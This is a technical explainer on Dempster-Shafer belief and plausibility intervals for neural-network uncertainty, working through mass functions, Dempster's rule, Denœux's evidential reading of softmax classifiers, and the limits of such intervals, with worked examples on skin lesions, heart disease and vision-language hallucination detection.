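# Belief and plausibility intervals as a measure of what a neural network does not know

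## What are belief and plausibility?

Dempster-Shafer theory, also called evidence theory, is a mathematical framework for reasoning from evidence that may be incomplete. It assigns two numbers, belief and plausibility, to each possible answer to a question, whereas ordinary probability theory assigns one. Belief is the share of the evidence that supports the answer, and plausibility is the share that is compatible with it, so plausibility is always at least as large as belief. Many machine-learning researchers interpret the gap between the two numbers as a measure of ignorance. Some have built neural networks that output belief and plausibility for every class, in the hope that a wide gap will warn users when little evidence supports a prediction.

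One number may not be enough to describe a network's uncertainty. Suppose a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant outputs 50% for malignant in three different cases. In the first, the photograph is too blurred to provide any evidence. In the second, the colour points strongly to malignancy, but the regular border points just as strongly the other way. In the third, the photograph clearly shows a type of lesion with thousands of records, half of which turned out to be malignant. A doctor would want to retake the blurred photograph and look into the contradiction between colour and border, but in the third case another photograph of the same kind would be a waste of time.

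### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty is usually divided into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or from overlap between classes, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be exactly as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary would show that the word means head. Most real questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on neural networks that can signal when they lack knowledge, gives the example of a gambler who must choose among roulette wheels without knowing how any of them works. Each spin is a matter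 of chance, and the gambler also does not know the odds.

The split matters in practice when a person can decline to answer, wait, or collect more information. It arguably doesn't matter when they have to answer at once, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that Bayesian statisticians often make this point.

The line between epistemic uncertainty and chance also depends on how the problem is defined. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, draws the line at the true class probabilities for a given input. Someone who knew these exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty left, even if they were 50–50. But the probabilities depend on what the input contains. Half of the lesions that look a certain way in a photograph may be malignant, yet adding a biopsy result might separate the malignant ones from the benign ones completely. Uncertainty that counted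 as chance with only the photograph would then turn out to be missing information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the two kinds make sense only relative to a fixed set of inputs, outputs and candidate models.

Even for a fixed problem, "more evidence could reduce it" doesn't specify which evidence. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the training data are at input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. The label at input 1 is determined by a hidden bit, which is also set by a fair coin. The training data carry no information about this bit, so the label at input 1 stays completely uncertain however many examples arrive. A single observation at input 1 would remove all the uncertainty. None of that uncertainty is chance, since anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the label. Young uses this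 example to prove that two common views of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. One identifies it with a standard information-theoretic quantity (how much knowing the hidden facts would reduce uncertainty about the answer), and the other defines it as the part of uncertainty that vanishes as training data grow. Anyone who reads a gap as epistemic uncertainty because it "would shrink with more data" therefore has to specify where the data come from.

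Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, give the example of a learner that has narrowed the probability of an event down to two candidates, 0 and 1. One common definition measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining candidates differ, so the learner's uncertainty is at its maximum. Under another definition, which counts the remaining candidates, it is close to zero because only two are left.

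### What a standard classifier outputs

An ordinary neural classifier makes no attempt at the distinction. Its layers turn the input, say the pixel values of a photograph, into a list of numbers known as features, and the last layer combines the features into one score $z_k$ for each class $k$. Softmax then turns the $K$ scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{z_l}}$$

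Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the weights of all the layers to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are on examples with known labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. With the scores above, the loss is about 0.41 if the correct class has the highest score and about 2.41 if it has the lowest. The labels record which class was correct but not how much evidence the photograph contained, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that data sets normally contain no such "ground truth" for uncertainty.

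Bayesian statistics deals with uncertainty about a model by averaging over many candidate models, but the average alone does not show how much the candidates differ. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average probability of heads is 1/2, the same as for a coin known to be fair. Averaging removes the spread of candidate biases, which is wide for the first coin and zero for the fair one. They quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who observed that not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal are "two quite different states of knowledge".

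If we represent ignorance with a uniform distribution over the answers, the probabilities depend on how we phrase the question, which is a well-known difficulty. Suppose we know only that a cube's side measures between 1 and 3 centimetres. A uniform distribution over the side gives a probability of 0.5 that the side is below 2 centimetres, which is the same event as a volume below 8 cubic centimetres. A uniform distribution over the volume, which runs from 1 to 27 cubic centimetres, gives that event a probability of about 0.27. The philosopher Nicholas Smith reports that, over the last half century, considerations about respecting the evidence have convinced many philosophers that single probabilities are the wrong model for degrees of belief.

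### Putting weight on sets of answers

Dempster-Shafer theory deals with this by letting evidence support a set of answers without dividing the support among the members. Azzolini, Riguzzi and Swift (2025), in *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs*, illustrate the idea with an urn in which 30% of the balls are red, 10% are blue, and the remaining 60% are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Between 10% and 70% of the balls are therefore blue, and between 0% and 60% are yellow. For each color, the lower bound is the belief and the upper bound is the plausibility. For red, both are 30%.

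The formal version starts from the frame, written Θ, which is the set of all possible answers. The answers must exclude one another and one of them must be true. In classification the frame is the list of classes. A mass function $m$ then spreads a total weight of 1 over the subsets of Θ, with nothing on the empty set:

$$m(\emptyset) = 0, \qquad \sum_{A \subseteq \Theta} m(A) = 1$$

The number $m(A)$ is the weight of the evidence that the answer is in $A$ and nothing more specific. *Quantification of Prediction Uncertainty using Random Fuzzy Sets* (Denœux, 2026) describes it as the probability that the evidence shows only that the answer is in $A$. A set with positive mass is called a focal set. In the urn example, the focal sets are {red}, {blue} and {blue, yellow}, with masses 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6.

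Belief and plausibility are both sums of masses, and they differ only in which focal sets they include:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B) = 1 - \mathrm{Bel}(\text{not } A)$$

Belief in $A$ is the total mass of the focal sets that lie wholly inside $A$, because evidence for any of those sets implies $A$. Plausibility is the total mass of the focal sets that overlap $A$. The equation on the right follows because a focal set that does not overlap $A$ must lie inside its complement, so doubt about $A$ is the same as belief in its complement.

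Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023), in *Random-Set Neural Networks*, use a small example with three classes, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. The masses are

$$m(\{c_1\}) = 0.5, \quad m(\{c_1, c_2\}) = 0.4, \quad m(\{c_3\}) = 0.1$$

One can picture a photograph in which half of the evidence points to a cat ($c_1$), a large part shows only that the animal is a cat or a fox ($c_2$), and a little suggests a rabbit ($c_3$). The belief in $c_1$ is 0.5, since {$c_1$} is the only focal set inside {$c_1$}. Its plausibility is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. For $c_2$ no focal set lies inside {$c_2$}, so the belief is 0, while the shared set makes the plausibility 0.4. The same sums for all the non-empty subsets give:

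| Set | Belief | Plausibility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| {c1} | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| {c2} | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| {c3} | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| {c1, c2} | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {c1, c3} | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| {c2, c3} | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Θ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Belief does not add up the way probability does. The beliefs in $c_1$ and $c_2$ come to 0.5 together, but the belief in "$c_1$ or $c_2$" is 0.9. The missing 0.4 is exactly the mass on the pair, and this is how one recovers masses from beliefs: 0.9 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.4. The general formula, known as Möbius inversion, subtracts and adds back the beliefs in smaller sets,

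$$m(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A \setminus B|}\, \mathrm{Bel}(B)$$

where $|A \setminus B|$ is the number of members of $A$ that are not in $B$. So the masses and the beliefs contain the same information, and a network may output either.

For a single class $c$, the gap between belief and plausibility is the total mass on larger sets that contain $c$, because plausibility counts every focal set that contains $c$ and belief counts only {$c$}. This gap can differ from the ignorance mass $m(\Theta)$, which is the mass on the whole frame. In the example, $m(\Theta)$ is 0, but $c_1$ and $c_2$ both have a gap of 0.4 because the evidence rules out the rabbit but is too weak to separate the cat from the fox.

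### Sets of probabilities, and single ones

An ordinary probability distribution is compatible with the masses if it gives every set of classes at least its belief and at most its plausibility. In the example, $c_3$ must get exactly 0.1 and $c_1$ at least 0.5. The remaining 0.4 can be split between $c_1$ and $c_2$ in any way, so the compatible distributions range from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.9, 0, 0.1). Together they form a credal set. In general, a credal set of this kind contains every probability distribution $P$ with $\mathrm{Bel}(A) \leq P(A)$ for all sets $A$, and the upper bounds by plausibility follow automatically.

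If one had to name a single distribution, the obvious thing is to split the disputed 0.4 evenly. The pignistic probability does this for every focal set, sharing its mass equally among its members:

$$\mathrm{BetP}(c) = \sum_{A \ni c} \frac{m(A)}{|A|}$$

For $c_1$ this gives 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.7, for $c_2$ it gives 0.2, and $c_3$ stays at 0.1. The name comes from the Latin for a wager, and Philippe Smets proposed using this probability to make decisions. Manchingal and colleagues point out that it is the centre of mass of the credal set. In the example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is halfway between the two end points.

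If all the mass is on Θ, every class has belief 0 and plausibility 1, and the credal set contains every distribution over the classes. This is how the theory expresses complete ignorance. It handles the cube example consistently, because both "side below 2 centimetres" and "volume below 8 cubic centimetres" get the interval [0, 1]. If all the mass is instead on single classes, belief and plausibility are equal, and the masses form an ordinary probability distribution. Masses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the three single classes give the same pignistic probability as the worked example, although the worked example leaves $c_1$ anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. Reporting only the pignistic probability therefore omits the gap between belief and plausibility.

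Intervals lose some information too. The learner that Kirchhof and colleagues describe, for whom only the probabilities 0 and 1 are still possible, would get the interval [0, 1], and so would a learner for whom every value in between was also possible. The bounds record only the lowest and highest candidates, not which values between them remain possible. An interval therefore fits the side of that dispute that measures uncertainty by disagreement among the candidates.

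### Where the theory comes from, and how it combines evidence

Upper and lower probabilities of this kind go back to the statistician Arthur Dempster, whose *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967) starts from a chance experiment in which each outcome corresponds to a set of possible values. Manchingal and colleagues illustrate this with a fair die on which someone has covered faces 1 and 2. When a covered face comes up, an observer learns only that the result is 1 or 2, so the set {1, 2} gets mass 1/3. Each visible face gets 1/6, and the result "1" has belief 0 and plausibility 1/3.

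Dempster wanted a method of statistical inference. Glenn Shafer, then a doctoral student, saw in it a general calculus for evidence of any kind. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls renaming Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief" in a dissertation submitted in 1973, and then writing the 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. By Shafer's account, the part of the book that caught on was its introductory chapters, partly because they represented ignorance as zero belief on both sides of a question. Shafer regards the reading of belief as a lower bound on some unknown probability as a different theory, so the credal set above is one of several interpretations of the numbers. In the *Foreword* to a collection of papers on the subject, Shafer traces the joint name "Dempster-Shafer" to a 1981 article by J. A. Barnett that brought belief functions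 into artificial intelligence.

Dempster's 1967 paper also contained a rule for combining sources of information, and neural networks lean on it heavily. Take two mass functions $m_1$ and $m_2$ on the same frame. Dempster's rule goes through every pair of focal sets, one from each source, multiplies the two masses, and gives the product to the intersection of the two sets. If one source supports "cat or fox" and the other supports "fox or rabbit", the product goes to "fox". Some pairs have no member in common, and their products add up to the conflict, κ:

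$$\kappa = \sum_{B \cap C = \emptyset} m_1(B)\, m_2(C)$$

The rule discards that part and rescales the rest so that the total is 1 again. With $m_{12}$ for the combined mass function:

$$m_{12}(A) = \frac{\sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\, m_2(C)}{1-\kappa}, \qquad A \neq \emptyset$$

Suppose two sources each assign mass 0.5 to {$c_1$} and the other 0.5 to Θ. Multiplying their masses gives four products of 0.25. Three go to {$c_1$}, since {$c_1$} intersected with itself or with Θ is {$c_1$}, and the fourth goes to Θ. The sources don't conflict, so κ is 0 and no rescaling is needed. The combined mass on {$c_1$} is 0.75, which narrows the interval for $c_1$ from [0.5, 1] to [0.75, 1].

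Shafer traces the same sum to a rule about testimony from Bishop George Hooper, who considered independent witnesses in the seventeenth century. If two witnesses are reliable with probabilities $s_1$ and $s_2$, they are both unreliable with probability $(1-s_1)(1-s_2)$, so their agreement supports the event to the degree $1-(1-s_1)(1-s_2)$. *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Denœux, 2018) follows Shafer in calling $-\ln(1-s)$ the weight of evidence, so that the weights of agreeing sources add up.

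Ten agreeing sources with a support of 0.5 each would bring the combined support to 0.999. This is reasonable if the sources are like ten separate witnesses, but not if they are like one witness interviewed ten times. Shafer therefore restricted the rule to "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". The features that a neural network computes all come from the same photograph and the same training set, so it is far from obvious that they are distinct in this sense. If a gap has narrowed through many combinations, its width is only as reliable as the assumption that they are.

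The lesion that came out at 50% can have different masses depending on the reason for the 50%. If the photograph is blurred, all the mass stays on Θ. If colour and border disagree, suppose that the colour puts 0.9 on malignant and the border puts 0.9 on benign, each leaving 0.1 on Θ. The product of the two large masses, 0.81, falls on an empty intersection, so κ is 0.81. This leaves 0.09 on each class and 0.01 on Θ, and dividing by 0.19 rescales these to about 0.47 and 0.05. If the lesion is of the well-documented type, the mass is 0.5 on each class without any combining.

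| Situation | m(benign) | m(malignant) | m(Θ) | Interval for malignant | κ | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] | 0 | 0.5 |
| Colour and border disagree | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 | [0.47, 0.53] | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Known even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | [0.5, 0.5] | none (one source) | 0.5 |

The interval clearly separates the blurred photograph from the other two cases, but it barely separates those two from each other. As the contradictory evidence gets stronger, the masses approach 0.5 and 0.5, which are exactly the values Denœux gives for maximal conflict and also the masses of a fair coin. After Dempster's rule rescales the masses, a strong contradiction therefore looks almost the same as a known even chance. Only κ distinguishes them, and the rule discards it after computing it. This rescaling is the most criticised step of the theory,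 mainly because of a medical example by Lotfi Zadeh, and it has prompted several rival rules.

### The number of sets

Allowing mass on any set of answers takes much more computation as the number of classes grows, because a frame with $K$ classes has $2^K$ subsets. Three classes give 8, counting the empty set, which the table above omits. Ten classes give 1,024, and a hundred, a modest number for an image classifier, give about $10^{30}$. An ordinary classifier needs one output per class, but a network that gave a belief for every subset would need $2^K$ outputs. Manchingal and colleagues give this as their reason for not building their network that way. Dempster's rule also takes more computation, since it works through pairs of focal sets.

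Every workable design therefore allows mass on only a small selection of sets, which limits the gaps it can represent. The simplest option is to allow only the single classes and Θ, which takes 101 numbers for a hundred classes. Θ is then the only larger set that contains any given class, so every class has the same gap, equal to the ignorance mass. Such a network could not represent the photograph of the cat or fox, where two classes have a gap of 0.4 and the third has none.

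## What belief function lies behind a softmax output?

An ordinary softmax classifier outputs one probability per class and no intervals, but its last layer contains nearly everything needed to calculate them. Denœux proved in 2018 that treating each feature as a piece of evidence, combining the evidence with Dempster's rule, and rescaling the class plausibilities to sum to 1 gives exactly the softmax probabilities. The proof covers every classifier that ends in a weighted sum of features followed by softmax, including deep networks and logistic regression, which applies the weighted sum directly to the inputs. Belief and plausibility can therefore be calculated for networks that were not trained to produce them, but their values depend on a choice that training does not determine.

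### Two classes, step by step

Suppose the classes are malignant (θ₁) and benign (θ₂). Softmax then depends only on the difference between the two class scores, which is itself a weighted sum. Write $\phi_j(x)$ for the value of feature $j$ on the input $x$, $\beta_j$ for its coefficient, and $\beta_0$ for the bias, a constant that is the same for all inputs. The score difference $z$ and the probability of malignant are

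$$z = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \beta_j \phi_j(x), \qquad p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Denœux divides the bias among the $J$ features, giving feature $j$ a share $\alpha_j$. Each feature then has a signed weight of evidence:

$$w_j = \beta_j \phi_j(x) + \alpha_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_j = \beta_0$$

Positive weights are evidence for malignant, negative weights are evidence for benign, and the weights add up to $z$. A degree of support $s$ has a weight of evidence of $-\ln(1-s)$, so a feature with weight 2 supports malignant by putting mass $1-e^{-2}$, or about 0.86, on {θ₁} and leaving 0.14 on Θ. A mass function with a single focal set besides Θ is called simple.

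Weights that support the same class add up under Dempster's rule, so the $J$ features reduce to two totals. The total $w^+$ is the sum of the positive weights, and $w^-$ is the sum of the negative ones with the minus sign dropped. What remains is to combine one simple mass function for malignant with one for benign. The product of the two committed masses falls on an empty intersection and is the conflict:

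$$\kappa = (1-e^{-w^+})(1-e^{-w^-})$$

The other three products, rescaled, are the masses:

$$m(\{\theta_1\}) = \frac{(1-e^{-w^+})\,e^{-w^-}}{1-\kappa}, \quad m(\{\theta_2\}) = \frac{(1-e^{-w^-})\,e^{-w^+}}{1-\kappa}, \quad m(\Theta) = \frac{e^{-w^+-w^-}}{1-\kappa}$$

Multiplying top and bottom by $e^{w^+ + w^-}$ makes them easier to read. With $D = e^{w^+} + e^{w^-} - 1$,

$$m(\{\theta_1\}) = \frac{e^{w^+}-1}{D}, \qquad m(\{\theta_2\}) = \frac{e^{w^-}-1}{D}, \qquad m(\Theta) = \frac{1}{D}$$

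The plausibility of each class is its own mass plus $m(\Theta)$, which gives $e^{w^+}/D$ for malignant and $e^{w^-}/D$ for benign. Dividing the plausibility of malignant by the sum of the two gives

$$\frac{e^{w^+}}{e^{w^+}+e^{w^-}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^+-w^-)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

because $w^+ - w^-$ is the sum of all the weights, which is $z$. This is the classifier's output, with no approximation anywhere.

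Normalised plausibility differs from pignistic probability, which shares the mass on Θ equally among the classes. With $w^+ = 1$ and $w^- = 0$, the softmax output is 0.73 and the pignistic probability is 0.82. Recovering masses from a softmax output therefore has to start from the plausibilities.

### Two inputs with a probability of 0.5

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, but the masses depend on both. When the totals are equal the probability is 0.5, whatever their size:

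| Totals | m(θ₁) | m(θ₂) | m(Θ) | Interval for each class | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w⁺ = w⁻ = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.83 | [0.09, 0.91] | 0.01 |
| w⁺ = w⁻ = 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 | [0.49, 0.51] | 0.90 |

The input with totals of 0.1 resembles the blurred photograph, and the input with totals of 3 resembles the lesion whose colour and border disagree. For the second input, the gap of 0.03 between belief and plausibility again makes a strong contradiction look like a known even chance, so a program has to save κ before Dempster's rule rescales the masses.

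The classifier has no separate way to represent a chance that really is even. If half of the thousands of lesions of one type were malignant, training would push the score for that type towards 0. A score of 0 can come only from weights that are all near zero or from larger weights that cancel. The interval is wide in the first case and κ is high in the second, even though the data established the odds in both.

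### Many classes

With $K$ classes, each feature has one weight per class, $w_{jk} = \beta_{jk}\phi_j(x) + \alpha_{jk}$. A positive weight supports $\{\theta_k\}$, and a negative weight supports its complement, "any class but $\theta_k$". The weights for and against each class add up to the totals $w_k^+$ and $w_k^-$.

The softmax probabilities arise because Dempster's rule multiplies the separate plausibilities of each single class, up to a factor common to all classes. Evidence of weight $w$ against θₖ multiplies the plausibility of θₖ by $e^{-w}$ and leaves those of the other classes unchanged. Evidence of weight $w$ for θₖ multiplies the plausibility of every other class by $e^{-w}$, which after rescaling is the same as multiplying that of θₖ by $e^{w}$. The final plausibility of θₖ is therefore proportional to $e^{w_k^+ - w_k^-}$. The exponent equals the class score plus a constant shared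 by all classes, so rescaling the plausibilities to sum to 1 gives the softmax probabilities.

The masses are more complicated. For any set $A$ of two or more classes,

$$m(A) \propto \prod_{\theta_k \notin A}\left(1-e^{-w_k^-}\right) \prod_{\theta_k \in A} e^{-w_k^-}$$

and for a single class,

$$m(\{\theta_k\}) \propto e^{-w_k^-}\Big(e^{w_k^+} - 1 + \prod_{l \neq k}\left(1-e^{-w_l^-}\right)\Big)$$

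Mass on a set of several classes comes from evidence against the classes outside it. If the photograph provides strong evidence against rabbit but none that separates cat from fox, the classifier puts mass on {cat, fox}. A softmax classifier can therefore represent this case, which a design restricted to single classes and Θ cannot.

The full list of masses covers $2^K$ focal sets, according to the documentation of *R/calcm.R*, which prepares the coefficients for this calculation. The interval for a single class can be computed without the list because the missing constant of proportionality also has a closed form.

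### What training leaves open

The bias shares $\alpha_j$ appear in every mass, but the probabilities depend only on their sum. Take two features and a bias of 0, and suppose that the products $\beta_j\phi_j(x)$ are 3 and −3 for photograph A and 0 and 0 for photograph B. Both photographs have a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. If both bias shares are 0, A has weights of 3 and −3, so its interval is [0.49, 0.51] and κ is 0.90. B has no evidence, so its interval is [0, 1]. If the shares are instead −3 and 3, which also sum to 0, the weights become 0 and 0 for A and −3 and 3 for B, and the two photographs swap intervals. The probabilities and the loss are the same for either split on every input, so training data cannot determine the split, and statisticians call the individual shares unidentifiable.

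With more than two classes there is a further freedom, because adding the same number to every class score leaves softmax unchanged. Suppose the last layer has a single feature, so that each class has one weight, equal to its score. All three rows below have softmax probabilities of 0.47 for cat, 0.47 for fox and 0.06 for rabbit:

| Scores (cat, fox, rabbit) | m(cat) | m(fox) | m(cat or fox) | m(Θ) | Interval for cat |
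|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.07 | [0.46, 0.54] |
| 0, 0, −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | [0, 1] |
| 0.67, 0.67, −1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.09 | [0.33, 0.67] |

Scores of 2, 2 and 0 provide equally strong support for the cat and the fox. Scores of 0, 0 and −2 provide only evidence against the rabbit. The gap between belief and plausibility for the cat is 0.07 in the first case and 1 in the second.

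The table also shows a weakness in κ. Denœux pools all the evidence for classes, then all the evidence against classes, and defines κ as the conflict between the two pools. This κ is 0 in every row, even though the support for the cat and the support for the fox have a conflict of 0.75 in the row with scores of 2, 2 and 0. That conflict arises within the pool of positive evidence, and Dempster's rule removes it by rescaling. With many classes, a complete measure of conflict would have to include what the rule discards while forming each pool.

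### The least committed masses

Denœux settles the matter with the least commitment principle: of all the belief functions that fit the constraints, choose the one that commits to the least. Here the constraint is that the probabilities stay the same. To measure commitment, Denœux adds up the squared weights of evidence over the $n$ training examples. For two classes the problem is to choose the bias shares that minimise

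$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\beta_j\phi_j(x_i)+\alpha_j\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{J}\alpha_j=\beta_0$$

The solution has a closed form. If $\mu_j$ is the training average of feature $j$, and $\bar z$ is the average score, the weights become

$$w_j = \beta_j\left(\phi_j(x)-\mu_j\right) + \frac{\bar z}{J}$$

Each feature's evidence is its difference from the training average, times its coefficient, plus an equal share of the average score. If the products for A and B are typical of a training set in which each product averages 0, both bias shares are 0, so A is the contradictory photograph and B the empty one. Under this convention, "no evidence" means something close to "average features". The convention is sensible, but the average usually lies where training examples are plentiful, so it is odd for a measure of ignorance to be highest there.

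Using squares is also a convention. Denœux allows any positive power of the weights and chooses the square because it makes the calculation easy. In the cat-and-fox example, the sum of squares is smallest for scores of 0.67, 0.67 and −1.33, at 2.67, compared with 4 and 8 for the other two rows. The sum of absolute values is smallest for 0, 0 and −2, at 2, compared with 2.67 and 4. Using absolute values would therefore change the gap for the cat from 0.35 to 1, although both criteria measure commitment.

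The principle is closely linked to weight decay, a common training technique that adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss. When the features average 0 over the training set, the minimised sum of squared weights of evidence is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\beta_j^2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_j(x_i)^2 + \frac{n}{J}\beta_0^2$$

so smaller coefficients mean less committed masses. Denœux therefore reinterprets weight decay in the last layer as a rough way of applying the least commitment principle during training.

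Two networks that compute exactly the same function can have very different intervals. Suppose that two features always have the same value, that this value is 1 for the current input, and that their coefficients are 4 and −3 with no bias. The score is 1 and the probability is 0.73, with κ at 0.93 and an interval of [0.73, 0.74]. Coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same score on every input, but both weights support θ₁, so κ is 0 and the interval is [0.63, 1]. Weight decay pushes the coefficients towards this second pair, which has the smallest sum of squares of all pairs that sum to 1. Two copies of one measurement cannot contradict each other, so the conflict of 0.93 is an artefact of Dempster's rule, which treats them as independent evidence.

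Capellier, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2021), in *Fusion of neural networks, for LIDAR-based evidential road mapping*, used the two-class result in a system for self-driving cars. Their network labels each point from a laser scanner as road or not road, and the masses from successive scans accumulate in a map. They point out that the minimisation uses no labels, so the bias shares can be fitted on unlabelled recordings, which are easy to collect. They also doubt that weight decay is enough in a deep network, because the earlier layers can enlarge the features and cancel the effect of smaller coefficients. They therefore normalise the features just before the last step, to give each an average of 0 and a fixed spread. Weight decay then directly reduces the sum that the least commitment principle minimises.

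### Other belief functions for the same classifier

The form of the belief function is open as well. In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) interpret the same softmax layer as a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible class probabilities whose parameters act roughly like counts of evidence. They set the parameter for class $k$ to $e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the score for that class, so the average of the distribution is exactly the softmax output. The ratio of the number of classes to the sum of the parameters is larger when there is less evidence. For two classes with scores of 0 and 0 this ratio is 1, with 3 and 3 it is 0.05, and with −3 and −3 it is about 20, although the probabilities are 0.5 every time. Because the ratio can exceed 1, Hayta and colleagues decline to interpret it as an ignorance mass. A loss that depends only on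 the probabilities does not determine the ratio either.

Both constructions also take the fitted coefficients as given, regardless of how many examples they were fitted to. *Uncertainty Quantification in Logistic Regression using Random Fuzzy Sets and Belief Functions* derives a different belief function from the relative likelihood, which compares how well each candidate set of coefficients fits the data with how well the best one does. So even for logistic regression, there are several answers to which belief function lies behind an output.

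### Age and cholesterol

Denœux illustrates the least committed masses with data from a heart-disease study of white men aged 15 to 64 in a high-incidence region of South Africa. Of the 462 men, 160 had had a heart attack. The classifier is a logistic regression with only two inputs, age and LDL cholesterol, so readers can follow each piece of evidence by eye.

An age above about 50 is evidence for a heart attack, and a lower age is evidence against it. The cut-off for LDL is about 6.87. At its cut-off, an input has a weight of 0 and supports neither class. The men without a heart attack outnumber those with one, so the average score is negative and both cut-offs are above the average of their input.

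The ignorance mass is high when both inputs are near their cut-offs, as for a man of 50 with an LDL of 6.9. Conflict is high when the inputs disagree, as for a young man with very high LDL. Logistic regression gives both men a probability near 0.5, but Denœux's masses differ between them. A doctor might well respond differently too, perhaps by ordering another kind of test for the man of 50 and looking into the cause of the younger man's high cholesterol.

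However, the cut-offs depend on how the bias is split between age and LDL, so they are not facts about heart disease. Moving some of the bias from age to LDL would raise one cut-off and lower the other without changing any prediction, and the region of high ignorance would move with them. High ignorance here means that neither input, at these values, gives much evidence for either class. It does not mean that the study included few such men, since 50 is well inside its age range.

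In a simulated example from the same paper, Denœux drew 900 points from three overlapping bell-shaped distributions and trained a small network on them. The network put its mass on single classes where one class was dense, and on sets of classes where several overlapped. So the mass on larger sets at least partly reflected aleatoric uncertainty. The masses of individual features still help explain the network. One unit in the last hidden layer spread its mass over {θ₁}, {θ₁, θ₂} and {θ₁, θ₃} when its output was small, and over {θ₂}, {θ₃} and {θ₂, θ₃} when it was large, so it mainly separated θ₁ from the other classes.

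### Ignorance and conflict in larger models

The method needs no retraining, so it suits models that are expensive to train. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used conflict alone to detect answers that contradict an image, and reported average AUROC improvements of 4%, 10% and 7% on three models over the uncertainty scores it was compared with. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored conflict and ignorance separately on four models that answer questions about images. On questions designed to provoke hallucinations, conflict separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.66 for ignorance. On images with unusual style or quality, ignorance had the higher AUROC, 0.95 against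 0.89 for conflict.

This supports the idea that the two scores carry different information, but the pattern did not hold for every model. For InternVL2.5, one of the four, ignorance detected hallucinations better than conflict did, by 0.77 to 0.61. The entropy of the ordinary softmax probabilities averaged 0.74 on hallucinations, almost as good as conflict. The scores also differ from Denœux's masses in two ways. First, ignorance here is the sum of the mass that evidence against each possible output leaves on Θ, and it excludes evidence in favour. Second, the 2026 paper applies the least commitment principle to the words of a single answer, not to the training set, so the neutral point is that answer's own average. A high ignorance score therefore cannot by itself show that an input is unlike the training data.

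### Far from the training data

Each weight of evidence is a multiple of its feature plus a constant. If the multiple isn't zero, the weight grows in magnitude without limit as the feature moves away from its cut-off in either direction. The ignorance mass for two classes is $1/(e^{w^+}+e^{w^-}-1)$, which shrinks towards zero as the weights grow. The formula has no term for how many training examples lie nearby.

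Suppose that in the heart-disease classifier an age of 60, ten years above the cut-off, has a weight of 0.5. If a typing error turned a man's age from 64 into 640, the weight would be 29.5. With LDL at its cut-off, the ignorance mass would be about $10^{-13}$, and the interval would show almost complete certainty of a heart attack. An input that is unusual only in ways the features don't register would get the same interval as a familiar one.

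A better choice of bias shares cannot repair this. The gap for the most probable class consists of mass on sets that also contain a rival, so it cannot exceed the summed plausibilities of the rivals. Plausibilities are proportional to the softmax probabilities, and none is greater than 1. If $p$ is the highest softmax probability, it follows that

$$\text{gap} \leq \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For every mass function whose normalised plausibilities are the softmax output, the gap between belief and plausibility is at most about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and about 0.11 at 0.9. The intervals can therefore be used to distinguish between reasons for an uncertain prediction, but not to identify confident predictions that should be doubted.

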